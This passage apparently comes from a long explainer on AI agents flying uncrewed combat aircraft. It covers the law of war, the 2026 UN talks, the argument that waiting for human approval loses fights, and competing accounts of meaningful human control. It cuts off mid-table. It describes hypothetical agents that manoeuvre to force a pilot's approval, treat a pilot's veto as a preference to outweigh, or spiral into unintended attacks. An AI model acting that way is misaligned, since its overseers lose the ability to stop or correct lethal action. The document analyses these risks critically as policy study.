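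The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, but the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The directive already relies on the office to set standards for realistic tests and judge whether weapons meet them. Measuring how often operators fail to notice a wrong target can take hundreds of trials. Simulators can reduce the flying hours needed, but pilots must still take part because the test measures their judgement. Congress can reject the cut, but if it passes both the cut and the new duties, the office will have to check more with far less money.

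### What the law of war requires

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places its duties on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, gives "those who plan or decide upon an attack" the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution described earlier. These include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Once an attack is under way, the duty to cancel or suspend it falls on whoever controls it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts these basic duties.

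These detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land. For combat in the air, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, which lawyers usually read as slightly less demanding. A fight over open sea therefore raises fewer legal questions than one over a city, where wreckage and missed shots can fall on people, although airliners are legally protected over both.

The words "plan or decide" cover more than the person who approves the shot. In the escort example, they cover the mission commander who set the limits and the pilot who approved the first two targets. They may also cover senior officers who approved the rules of engagement, depending on how closely those rules dictated the attack. None of them can pass the duty to the software.

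The treaty doesn't specify how long before a shot a person can make these judgements, and the answer depends largely on what counts as one attack. If the whole 90-minute escort is a single attack, the mission commander can make the main judgements before take-off. If each missile launch is a separate attack, somebody has to verify each target, and a commander who never saw the track has approved only a description of what a target should look like.

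Supporters of delegation can point out that the law already tolerates weapons that nobody can call back. An AIM-120 might fly for half a minute after launch, and few people would call it unlawful because it can't be recalled. But much less can change in half a minute than in an hour and a half. The duty to cancel also gives planners a reason to keep a working link wherever feasible and to plan for jamming. The law can therefore permit delegation over an empty stretch of sea, but the case for it weakens as the mission gets longer and civilians get closer.

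### The UN talks

Countries have been discussing specific rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In September 2026, US and Russian opposition was already raising doubts about whether they would reach an agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

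The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and delegates had to continue informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one.

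Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters gave way. They first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia then objected to the word "negotiate" and to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but Stanciuc's account of the outcome is similar.

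Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a group of experts to report back in 2028. The instrument may or may not be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted binding rules within a year, and it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The decision creates no new duties concerning CCAs. The US aircraft should enter service around the end of the decade, so an agreement in 2028 could still come first, but any member state could block it.

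### Britain, Australia and Turkey

Other countries building uncrewed fighters use similarly flexible language. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. In a related document, Britain promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain accepts the campaigners' phrase, but its wording could allow an operator to approve each shot in one setting and a commander to set limits beforehand in another. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries resisting binding rules at the UN talks.

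Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. The Cove describes Australia's position in the UN talks as "permissive in form". Australia has so far been more cautious in practice than that description suggests. An operator aboard a radar aircraft authorised the MQ-28's first missile shot.

The same EU diplomats listed Turkey among the countries resisting binding rules. Turkey's Kizilelma has already hit targets in the air and at sea, so the country has more immediate reason than most to care what a treaty would require of the person who gives the order to fire.

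## Does waiting for a human decision lose the fight?

The US Air Force promises that a person will decide on every shot a CCA takes, although the Pentagon's directive doesn't require it. Frank Kendall, who ran the service from 2021 to 2025, has said that a force that waits for people will lose. He is probably right about gun fights and some ambushes. His argument is much weaker for planned missile shots, because a person can often approve the target before the aircraft is in position to fire. There is also little evidence that China, the opponent Kendall worries about most, has decided to do without human approval.

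### The argument and who makes it

"If the human is in the loop, you will lose," Kendall told a defence conference in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. People could watch the agent, he said, but would lose if they tried to intervene. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The side that decides faster wins in air combat.
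2. Waiting for human consent costs a decisive amount of time.
3. Opponents will drop human consent.
4. Therefore, any force that keeps it will lose.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, similarly argues that as long as a person makes the decision, better software can speed up only the steps around it. Its main evidence comes from computer security, where attackers now exploit some newly disclosed flaws within a day, and it is more cautious about lethal force. The comparison with air combat is also loose, because choosing a target faster doesn't shorten the missile's flight time.

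Kendall's position is milder than his best-known line. In 2024 he said the Air Force would keep its policy of meaningful human control (Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024)). In July 2026 he said the service should "let the AI do it" once it was confident that software was better than people at deciding whom to kill (Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026)). This argument is about accuracy, so it would apply even if the pilot had plenty of time to decide.

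### Speed beside everything else

Most of the evidence that speed wins comes from dogfights. In one Chinese test, an agent flew a small drone against one that a person flew from the ground. The agent got behind its opponent and stayed there, and the team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds. The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* says the agent made 1,000 decisions a second.

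But the human pilot was flying by remote control, which adds delay, and Thirtyacre's pilots also did worse once their controls lagged. This was a single fight, and it doesn't show that 1,000 decisions a second were any better than ten. The project team, led by Huang Juntao of a Chinese military research institute, predicts that 25 to 40 per cent of future air combat will take place at close range, as stealth and jamming make long-range shots harder. Even this forecast, from people who build dogfighting agents, leaves most combat at longer range.

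At longer range, sensors can give a pilot more time than fast decisions save. When two formations close at 600 metres per second, detecting the enemy 15 kilometres farther away gives the pilot 25 extra seconds, which equals the entire human response time in the earlier missile example. A longer-range missile also gives its owner more time to choose when to fire. Stealth and jamming can eliminate this extra time.

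Numbers matter as well. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a simple model of this during the First World War:

strength = effectiveness of each aircraft × (number of aircraft)²

If waiting for consent made each aircraft 20 per cent less effective, 12 per cent more aircraft would restore the force's strength, because 0.8 × 1.12² is about 1. This calculation assumes that every aircraft can fire at any opponent, which is rarely true in the air. Extra CCAs would also help less if they all had to wait for the same pilot's approval.

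### What consent costs

Return to the planned missile shot, in which a CCA recommends firing at 70 kilometres and the pilot takes 25 seconds to approve. Suppose the opponent's agent fires immediately. If both missiles fly at the speed used in the ambush example and neither aircraft turns, the fight goes like this:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The opponent fires from 70 kilometres |
| 25 | The pilot's approval takes effect, and the CCA fires from 55 kilometres |
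| 47 | The opponent's missile arrives |
| 62 | The CCA's missile arrives |

The CCA fires well before the opponent's missile reaches it. Its own missile arrives only 15 seconds after the opponent's, because the aircraft have moved closer in the meantime. Those 15 seconds still matter because the CCA has to start evading before the 47-second mark and may be unable to keep guiding its missile, while the opponent can guide its own for longer.

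The pilot could avoid this delay by approving the target earlier. In the escort example, the pilot had 200 seconds to do so while the CCAs moved into position. Consent delays a shot only if the pilot gives it after the aircraft is ready to fire. The delay is most harmful in gun fights and ambushes.

Kendall's best evidence is about flying. He said the agent on his F-16 flight pulled up whenever it reached the 10,000-foot floor and then resumed the manoeuvre, and he judged it as good as the Air Force's best pilots "at this at least". His account is weak evidence about how much waiting for a person to approve a shot would hurt the agent's chances.

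A rough estimate of that cost is:

overall loss = share of fights too fast for consent × loss in those fights

Suppose a fifth of fights are too fast for a human decision, and requiring consent cuts the chance of winning those from 50 to 20 per cent. The overall chance of winning then falls from 50 to 44 per cent. If 40 per cent of fights were too fast, the top of Huang's range for close combat, the overall chance would fall to 38 per cent. An air force should take either drop seriously, but neither means that it "will lose". These figures are invented, and the real ones could be worse against an opponent who is good at forcing close fights.

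### When jamming makes the choice

An enemy can also remove human control by cutting the radio link, so that even an operator who decides quickly enough can no longer reach the drone. According to Wood and colleagues, Ukrainian firms see "last mile" autonomy, in which software finishes an attack after the link fails, as critical against Russian jamming. One firm, TAF Drones, sells a module for this.

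This gives air forces a reason for some autonomy apart from human reaction times. But jamming may also cut the agent off from other aircraft's sensors, making it more likely to misidentify a target when nobody can check its identification. The lost-link rule in the escort order addresses much of this problem by limiting the agent to targets the pilot has already approved.

### What China has shown and said

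Kendall has argued for at least ten years that opponents will be less careful. In 2016 he said that a side less worried about killing innocent people can decide more quickly (Breaking Defense, 2016). In 2024 he predicted that adversaries would relax their constraints further as the fighting got harder. This is plausible, and peacetime promises can't rule it out, but it is still a prediction.

China's published work on air combat agents began with training and research. *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* (Tate) describes a 2021 military newspaper report about an experienced pilot who fought an agent in a simulator and won at first. *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an assessment that the system appeared to be only for training pilots, and a warning about relying on state media. In 2025 a Chinese team working on infrared targeting stressed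 that its system was meant to improve fire control, not to carry out fully autonomous strikes (South China Morning Post, *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win*, 2025).

China's combat drones have advanced quickly. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reports that Beijing has publicised the GJ-11's first live-fire strike and its flights with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters. The FH-97A, a display model in 2022, is now in flight testing. Newdick (2026), in *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*, reports its maker's claim that it can detect and engage targets by itself once a human operator authorises the action. If so, it works much as the US Air Force says its own CCAs will. Photographs show the FH-97A with Chinese air force markings, but that doesn't prove the service has adopted it. Fan and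 Liang (2026), in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, reported for the state-run *Global Times* that Chinese industry has also shown models of a light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions.

None of these tests and displays shows a Chinese aircraft in service that attacks without human approval. The GJ-11's strike, like Turkey's test firings, doesn't show who gave the order.

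China's stated policy is that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control, according to a white paper its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2025. A defence ministry spokesman repeated this in March 2026 and criticised giving algorithms power over life and death (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). On 6 December, at a seminar with representatives of more than 30 countries, a Chinese air force official called for coordination on rules (Xinhua, *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence*, 2026).

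These statements would still allow a lot of autonomy. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* explains that under China's proposal at the UN talks, a weapon would be unacceptable only if it had all five of these features: lethality, no human intervention, no way to stop it, indiscriminate killing and "evolution". A CCA that chose its own targets but obeyed a recall order would lack at least one of them, so it would not count as unacceptable. An Indian think tank's report, the Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), questions whether China's practice matches its reassuring language.

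Kania (2020) concluded that outsiders could not assess with high confidence how far China had fielded more autonomous weapons. Outsiders can now see more of the aircraft, but not the rules for firing. That may never change, as Kendall (2026) explains in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, because human approval amounts to a switch, usually a digital one, that engineers could secretly let software close. Only very intrusive inspections would reveal this, and governments won't accept them. China can't verify the American promise either, so each side has a reason to prepare for the other to break its word.

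### The price of not asking

An opponent that stops requiring human consent also takes on new risks. China's drones will fly beside its own crewed fighters, so its commanders have to worry about friendly fire too. When Kendall made his case in 2016, US Army leaders replied that robots without a human in the loop would shoot civilians.

Suppose agents meet ten friendly aircraft for every enemy and, without human review, shoot down 0.5 per cent of the friendly ones. For every 100 enemies they meet, they will shoot down five friendly aircraft. If review would have prevented three of those losses, acting without it has to save three aircraft elsewhere to break even. This comparison leaves out airliners and the political damage from killing an ally's crew.

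The calculation depends on people catching mistakes. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, concede that human judgement causes delay but argue that the extra time allows "more accurate discernment". They offer no measurements, and the case of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado shows that a minute is not enough without the right information. The Cipher Brief argues that if people merely approve whatever the software recommends, their involvement slows a force down without making it safer.

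Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, agreed that a decision probably reaches the human operator too late. He concluded engineers should design in safeguards from the start, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). His worry about speed therefore supports more control before the fight, but doesn't by itself justify giving the agent wider authority to shoot.

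### The flash crash and "flash war"

Fast agents could also trigger attacks from each other. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, and others have warned of a "flash war", comparing it to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices were already falling that afternoon when they lost another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then regained most of it almost as quickly.

US regulators traced the crash partly to a program that was selling a large number of stock index futures at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

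Two air patrols could fall into a similar loop. Suppose side A answers each of B's moves with one *a* times as large, perhaps by flying closer, and B answers A's with one *b* times as large. Then:

growth per exchange = a × b

If a is 1.5 and b is 0.8, the moves grow by 20 per cent with each exchange and are about six times as large after ten. If B's software is more restrained and b is 0.6, the moves shrink to about a third of their original size after ten exchanges. One cautious side can stop the spiral, but it may give up a good position by doing so.

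As in finance, both sides' software could follow its instructions perfectly and still produce a result nobody wanted. Testing for this is even harder in air combat, because each air force keeps its software secret from the other. Requiring a person to approve every shot could act like the five-second pause, at least for the side that requires it.

The analogy with trading programs is weaker on scale. Those programs can make thousands of trades in seconds, but a CCA carries few missiles and may need minutes to reach its opponent. The aircraft would soon run out of weapons or fuel, which would end the loop. Turning a skirmish into a war would normally take decisions by senior commanders and political leaders, who have more time. People, though slower, also start fights by mistake, as the Vincennes case shows.

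War is more dangerous than the stock market in another respect. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades after the flash crash, but nobody can undo a missile hit, and no referee can pause both air forces. A "flash skirmish" that kills a crew is therefore easier to imagine than a flash war, but it could still lead to a war that unfolds at human speed.

### Free to manoeuvre, not to fire

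A popular compromise lets the agent manoeuvre freely while a person authorises each shot. The Gripen trial and the MQ-28's first missile shot both used versions of it. The agent can still manoeuvre at full speed, where speed matters most, but waiting for authorisation means it loses most chances to fire its gun and some brief chances to fire a missile.

Manoeuvring can also commit a commander to a fight. An agent that flies close to a crewed fighter and points its radar at it may provoke a shot, or get into a position where the pilot must either approve an attack or lose the aircraft. A minimum approach distance would reduce this risk but give up some positional advantage.

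Another compromise allows the agent to fire without approval only in defence. Kendall objects that defence can't be reliably separated from attack, since an air defence system can shoot down an airliner. The compromise may also help less than it seems to, because aircraft usually survive missiles by turning away, jamming them or releasing decoys, none of which requires authority to kill. In the ambush example, the agent could do all of this in the 20 seconds available. Shooting back wouldn't stop a missile already in flight, although it might force the enemy to turn away and stop guiding it. Authority to fire would help more if a CCA were protecting another aircraft from an enemy that hadn't fired yet, but then the agent would have to judge the enemy's intentions.

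A force can also save time by moving the decision closer to the fight. Verney and Vinçotte want to pass some authority from command centres down to fighter crews. This keeps a person involved and avoids waiting for headquarters, but gives the decision to someone who is busier and may see less of the battle.

Testers could measure how much each arrangement reduces combat performance by running the same simulated fights under different rules. They would base the delays on real pilots' response times and count the aircraft lost on each side, the shots that came too late and the attacks on wrong targets. Running about 1,100 fights under each of two rules would give an 80% chance of detecting the six-point fall estimated earlier. If each fight lasts half an hour, Sun and Tan's simulator could run all 2,200 one-against-one fights in about 11 hours on a desktop computer.

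The answer would be only as good as the simulated missiles and sensors. Computer-generated delays can't show whether a pilot would catch a mistake, so testing that requires pilots and planted errors. The most useful test of defensive fire would compare CCAs that may only evade with CCAs that may also shoot back, and would include some opponents who fly close but never intend to attack.

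## What can meaningful human control mean when no one can review each decision?

People can still have meaningful control over an air combat agent if someone who understands how it behaves sets its limits, and if the agent responds to the facts that matter to that person. This standard is weaker than requiring a human to decide on every attack, and some of the earliest supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" would reject it. There are four competing accounts of such control: informed consent to each attack, supervision with a veto, "tracking and tracing", and control spread across an organisation. Under the right conditions, an agent that asks before it fires meets all four. The accounts differ on whether an agent that keeps attacking after losing its radio link is still under meaningful control.

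### How the phrase began

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36, a British campaign group, with putting the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to two inconsistent British statements. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", but military doctrine from 2011 described letting a drone fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" that would be legal if the software could apply the law of war.

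The group's point was that "human control" alone promises very little. Somebody always sets some parameters before a mission, and Article 36 called that "clearly not sufficient". It listed three requirements for each attack:

- *Information*: the operator and the planners know the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- *Action*: an operator starts the attack by a positive act.
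- *Accountability*: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Article 36 held that one attack could include several targets, but that a weapon could not go on to further attacks that each needed a new human judgment. Its reasoning was partly legal. No formula determines how much civilian harm is excessive, so applying the rule of proportionality requires a moral choice, which Article 36 held that people must make.

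Later versions of the idea were looser. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed it in a 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. Roff has since written, for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that even Moyes's earliest arguments did not require physical control over the weapon. In her view, human control includes the processes and doctrine that people build up over time. This breadth helps explain the phrase's popularity, since a campaigner who wants a person to approve every shot and a general who wants to set limits beforehand can both support it.

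### Consent and supervision

*Informed consent* is closest to the 2013 wording. A person must know enough about each attack and then deliberately start it. Article 36 (2015) added that pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt is not enough. A pilot who studies a track for 15 seconds and then approves a planned missile shot could meet this standard.

*Supervision with an effective veto* lets the agent start an attack as long as a person can stop it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) restates conditions that the ICRC published in 2021. People must be able to judge whether the weapon's design or surroundings confine it to legitimate targets, and to intervene if not. This requires limits on the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation, and a way to switch it off in time. *Autonomous weapons systems,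 Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (Schwarz) finds that definitions of meaningful human control also usually require predictable software, adequate testing and trained operators.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from what makes people responsible for their own actions. Following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, they hold that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails this test because even a strong reason to act differently wouldn't change what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of its users' decision process and derive two necessary conditions for control.

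*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. For a CCA escorting a radar aircraft, it would mean:

- if an aircraft is attacking, the agent treats it as an attacker;
- if the same aircraft were not attacking, the agent would not.

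Both must hold with reasonable, though not perfect, reliability across a wide range of circumstances. Software can score well without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

In the earlier escort example, a CCA followed its order exactly when it fired on a damaged fighter that was turning for home. Whether it tracked the mission commander's reasons depends on the commander's aim. It did if the aim was to destroy enemy fighters, but not if the aim was to protect the radar aircraft, because then the fighter's retreat should have changed the CCA's behaviour.

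*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. This person needn't be the operator, and the understanding can come well before the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

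An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for military advantage, for example, is in control of it and therefore guilty of what it does.

### Control spread across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof (2018), in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, examines this question using an ordinary mission by a crewed aircraft. Her wider research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In her example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot flies to the release area, a computer suggests the best moment to drop the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot never sees the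 target or analyses whether the attack is legal.

Ekelhof thinks control belongs to the organisation, because different people set the objectives, approve the targets, estimate the harm and impose restrictions. Asking whether an individual pilot has meaningful control may therefore be the wrong question. For an air combat agent, the people involved would also include those who design and test the software.

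### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. Meaningful control of an attack requires a timely, informed human decision about that attack.
2. Air combat agents act too fast for people to make such decisions.
3. Therefore, nobody can have meaningful control of their attacks.

Schwarz comes close to this conclusion for AI weapons in general. She quotes Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, who warned that with a fast enough machine we "may not know until too late, when to turn it off". Some of her reasons have little to do with speed. People working with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning that suppresses doubt, and they can't see which features of the data led to a recommendation. Frequent software updates also make it hard for operators to learn how a system behaves. She doubts that morally meaningful control is possible,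 but she still thinks the phrase "meaningful human control" is useful in law as a minimum safeguard.

Supporters of informed consent accept premise 1 but can dispute premise 2, because in the planned missile shot the pilot had 50 seconds and needed 25. They can't claim that the pilot has enough time in gun fights and many ambushes, so they have to conclude that the agent must not fire in those cases. The argument then restricts what an air force may do, but doesn't show that control is impossible. Schwarz's other reasons are harder for them to answer because time alone doesn't prevent mistakes, as the Tornado shootdown showed.

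Supervision relaxes premise 1 by requiring only that a person have a chance to object. This saves less time than it seems to, because a person has to understand an attack just as well to veto it as to approve it. The supervisor must review even the attacks that need no veto. A recall avoids this problem because it doesn't require judging any particular target.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject premise 1. They argue that control doesn't require a person to be close to the event in time or space, as long as the system tracks the right reasons. The difficulty is then whether the system can recognize those reasons, rather than whether a person has time to act. In 2018 they doubted that robots on an open battlefield could track the reasons that the law of war requires. Software has improved a great deal since then, but even a perfect agent can't tell from a radar track whether the pilot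 of a damaged fighter has given up, because the track doesn't contain that information.

Ekelhof's example also counts against premise 1. If every attack needs an informed decision by the person who fires, air forces have lacked meaningful control over many routine bombing missions by crewed aircraft. But the compound in her example couldn't move, and people had examined that particular target before take-off. An enemy fighter, by contrast, appears during the mission, and the planners have approved only a description of it. Ekelhof notes that the pilot's legal role may be very different when targets emerge in flight. Her example therefore shows that the person who fires needn't be the one who judges the target, but it doesn't show that an attack can go ahead without anyone judging it.

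### Four test cases

The accounts differ most clearly when applied to the same situations:

| Is this under meaningful human control? | Informed consent | Supervision with a veto | Tracking and tracing | Spread control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent manoeuvres freely but asks before firing | Yes, if the pilot has time and information | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, if its manoeuvres also track | Yes, if planners limit its manoeuvres |
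| A pilot approves every shot in two seconds without understanding it | No | No | Only if someone else understands the agent | Only if someone else checked the target |
| An agent acts within limits after losing its link | Only for targets already approved | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Two agents' interaction causes an attack neither side intended | No | Only if someone notices early | No | Only if planners prepared for it |

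The US Air Force promises that its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) will ask a human for approval before firing. Article 36's requirements apply to starting the attack, so they don't directly cover manoeuvres that push the pilot into approving a shot. The tracking condition does, because testers can ask whether the agent would have kept its distance if the mission commander had wanted to avoid a fight.

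**The two-second pilot.** A pilot who approves a computer's suggestion within two seconds is formally in the loop, and the Pentagon's directive could class the weapon as semi-autonomous. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot also presses a switch when a computer suggests it, but other people have already studied the target compound. If an air battle manager has already identified the enemy fighters, the two-second pilot may likewise be the last step in a sound process. If everyone else is relying on the pilot to catch mistakes, nobody has checked for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure, in which the programmers know the system's weaknesses but assume that commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system, so no single person meets both parts of the tracing condition.

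The escort order let a CCA that had lost contact attack only targets the pilot had already approved. The pilot's consent still covers those attacks as long as the agent keeps following the right target and nothing important changes. If the order also allowed new targets, the pilot would not have consented to those attacks and could not veto them. The agent could still meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition if its surroundings helped. They point out that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it can't deal safely with cyclists. Closing an area of sea to civil aircraft would do the same for a CCA, so the same agent could be under meaningful control there but not near a busy air route.

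Two agents can start a fight that neither commander wanted, even if both obey their orders. Suppose side A's CCA may fire on any armed aircraft that closes on A's radar aircraft with its fire-control radar locked on. Side B's CCA closes and locks on whenever another aircraft approaches it. A's CCA flies out to take a look, B's CCA closes and locks on, and A's CCA fires.

A pilot on side A who had to approve the shot could refuse it, but would need to know that A's own approach had prompted the response. Otherwise the display would appear to show an unprovoked attack. Tracking fails because A's commander wanted to stop attackers, not aircraft reacting to A. Whether tracing fails is less clear. Each commander may understand their own agent and accept responsibility for it, but neither can predict what the two agents will do together, because each side keeps its software secret. No organisation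 runs both aircraft, either. Still, A's planners could foresee that such a loop was possible and order their agent to back away after one or two exchanges, and they would share the blame if they didn't.

### Control as a working relationship

Tracking and tracing say little about how a person and an agent work together during a mission. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, want to fill this gap with a *relational* account, which studies the pair instead of the human or machine alone. They focus on *responsivity*, a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully. Under their five working criteria, a machine should:

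- have the resources for its task, and report in good time when it lacks them;
- anticipate its human partner's needs, including signals the person has missed;
- make clear who is doing what;
- understand its surroundings and notice when they change;
- put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of its partner's local ones.

A responsive CCA might warn its pilot of a weakening link before it fails, and hold back routine messages while the pilot is evading a missile. But the rule about shared goals needs an exception for vetoes. Otherwise, an agent could treat a pilot's refusal to fire as a local preference that the mission's goals outweigh.

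Chiou and Lee found support for their criteria in earlier research but had not yet tested them on people. They also accept that complete control is impossible in open environments. Their approach could improve supervision, but it doesn't establish how much control is enough.

### The "extended" account

Amoroso and colleagues extend meaningful human control to software that recommends targets for a person to accept or reject. A CCA that asks before firing depends on the same kind of human judgement, although they are not writing about autonomous weapons. They argue that a person who formally makes the decision may still be a "rubber stamp", and that to have real control, the person must be able to check what the software has inferred, judge its advice carefully, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out bad recommendations.

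Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons people run out of time. The shortage is *inherent* when events cause it, as when a nuclear missile may land within 30 minutes. Faster warning software may not help much, because people need time to verify its output. The shortage is *induced* when superiors cause it. Their example comes from reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on unnamed sources, about Israeli targeting software in Gaza. One source said that people spent about 20 seconds on each target, and another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

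The distinction also applies to air combat. An ambush creates an inherent shortage of time, while a squadron that rated its pilots by how many shots they approved would induce a shortage even in fights that left plenty of time. Its commanders could end the induced shortage by changing how they rate pilots.

Amoroso and colleagues recommend displays that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that makes operators sceptical of the software. Slowing decisions could keep operators from being rushed unnecessarily, but it can't give them more time in an ambush. The chapter reports no trials of these proposals.

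### Is control in advance too remote?

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, argue that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. By contrast, the legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures before deploying the weapon.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come early, but disagree that existing procedures guarantee it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the staff's ability to switch it off, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, and the operators' training. A general may be required to weigh all this without being able to do so. An advance control directive,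 described earlier, is one way to prepare.

A commander's control depends less on how recently they made the decision than on whether anything could change before the attack that would have altered it, and whether the agent would detect that change. An old decision about a stable situation can therefore give a commander more control than a two-second decision about a confusing one. But when the agent can't sense a fact that would have altered the decision, critics are right to want a person involved close to the time of the attack.

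### The responsibility gap

If control is spread over many people, perhaps none of them is responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow popularized a version of this objection in 2007, asking who could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander couldn't predict what it would do, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

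One reply is to name a responsible person in advance, but that alone could produce a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that blaming someone who lacked real control is unfair, and add that courts would find it hard to do. Their tracing condition therefore requires someone who understands the agent, as well as a named person. If no one can understand the agent well enough, it isn't under meaningful human control, however many people have signed the order. The condition closes the responsibility gap by ruling out some uses of the weapon.

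It is hard to say how well a commander must understand a learned agent, because its moves are hard to predict. The commander may need to know only the range of things the agent might do, since no one can predict every move of a human wingman either. But an agent can't answer personally for a mistake as a wingman can, so its commander needs a better grasp of its likely errors. Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist, places more of the responsibility on developers. She told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more developers' decisions determine what happens (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

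Spreading control among several people can make an attack safer or more dangerous, depending on whether each person does their job. Suppose four people review a target and each independently catches half of all errors. One error in 16 gets past them all. If three of them skip the check because they assume someone else has done it, half the errors get through, although the paperwork still shows four reviews.

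### Is the phrase too vague?

In a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* questions whether the phrase adds anything to the law of war, which already requires attackers, for instance, to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects.

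That point is fair about information, but the original proposal went further than the law. Article 36, the group that made the proposal, pointed out that existing rules don't explicitly require human control of each attack. "Meaningful human control" is vague mainly because it covers several standards, each more precise than the phrase itself.

To apply tracking, people still have to decide whose reasons count and which reasons are relevant. A clearer definition of tracking wouldn't settle a dispute over whether an escort should spare a retreating fighter, but once a commander has decided, engineers can design for that decision. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have begun turning tracking into more specific design requirements for cars that switch between human and automatic driving.

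### Requirements that testers could check

For an air combat agent, the accounts lead to different tests:

| Account | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
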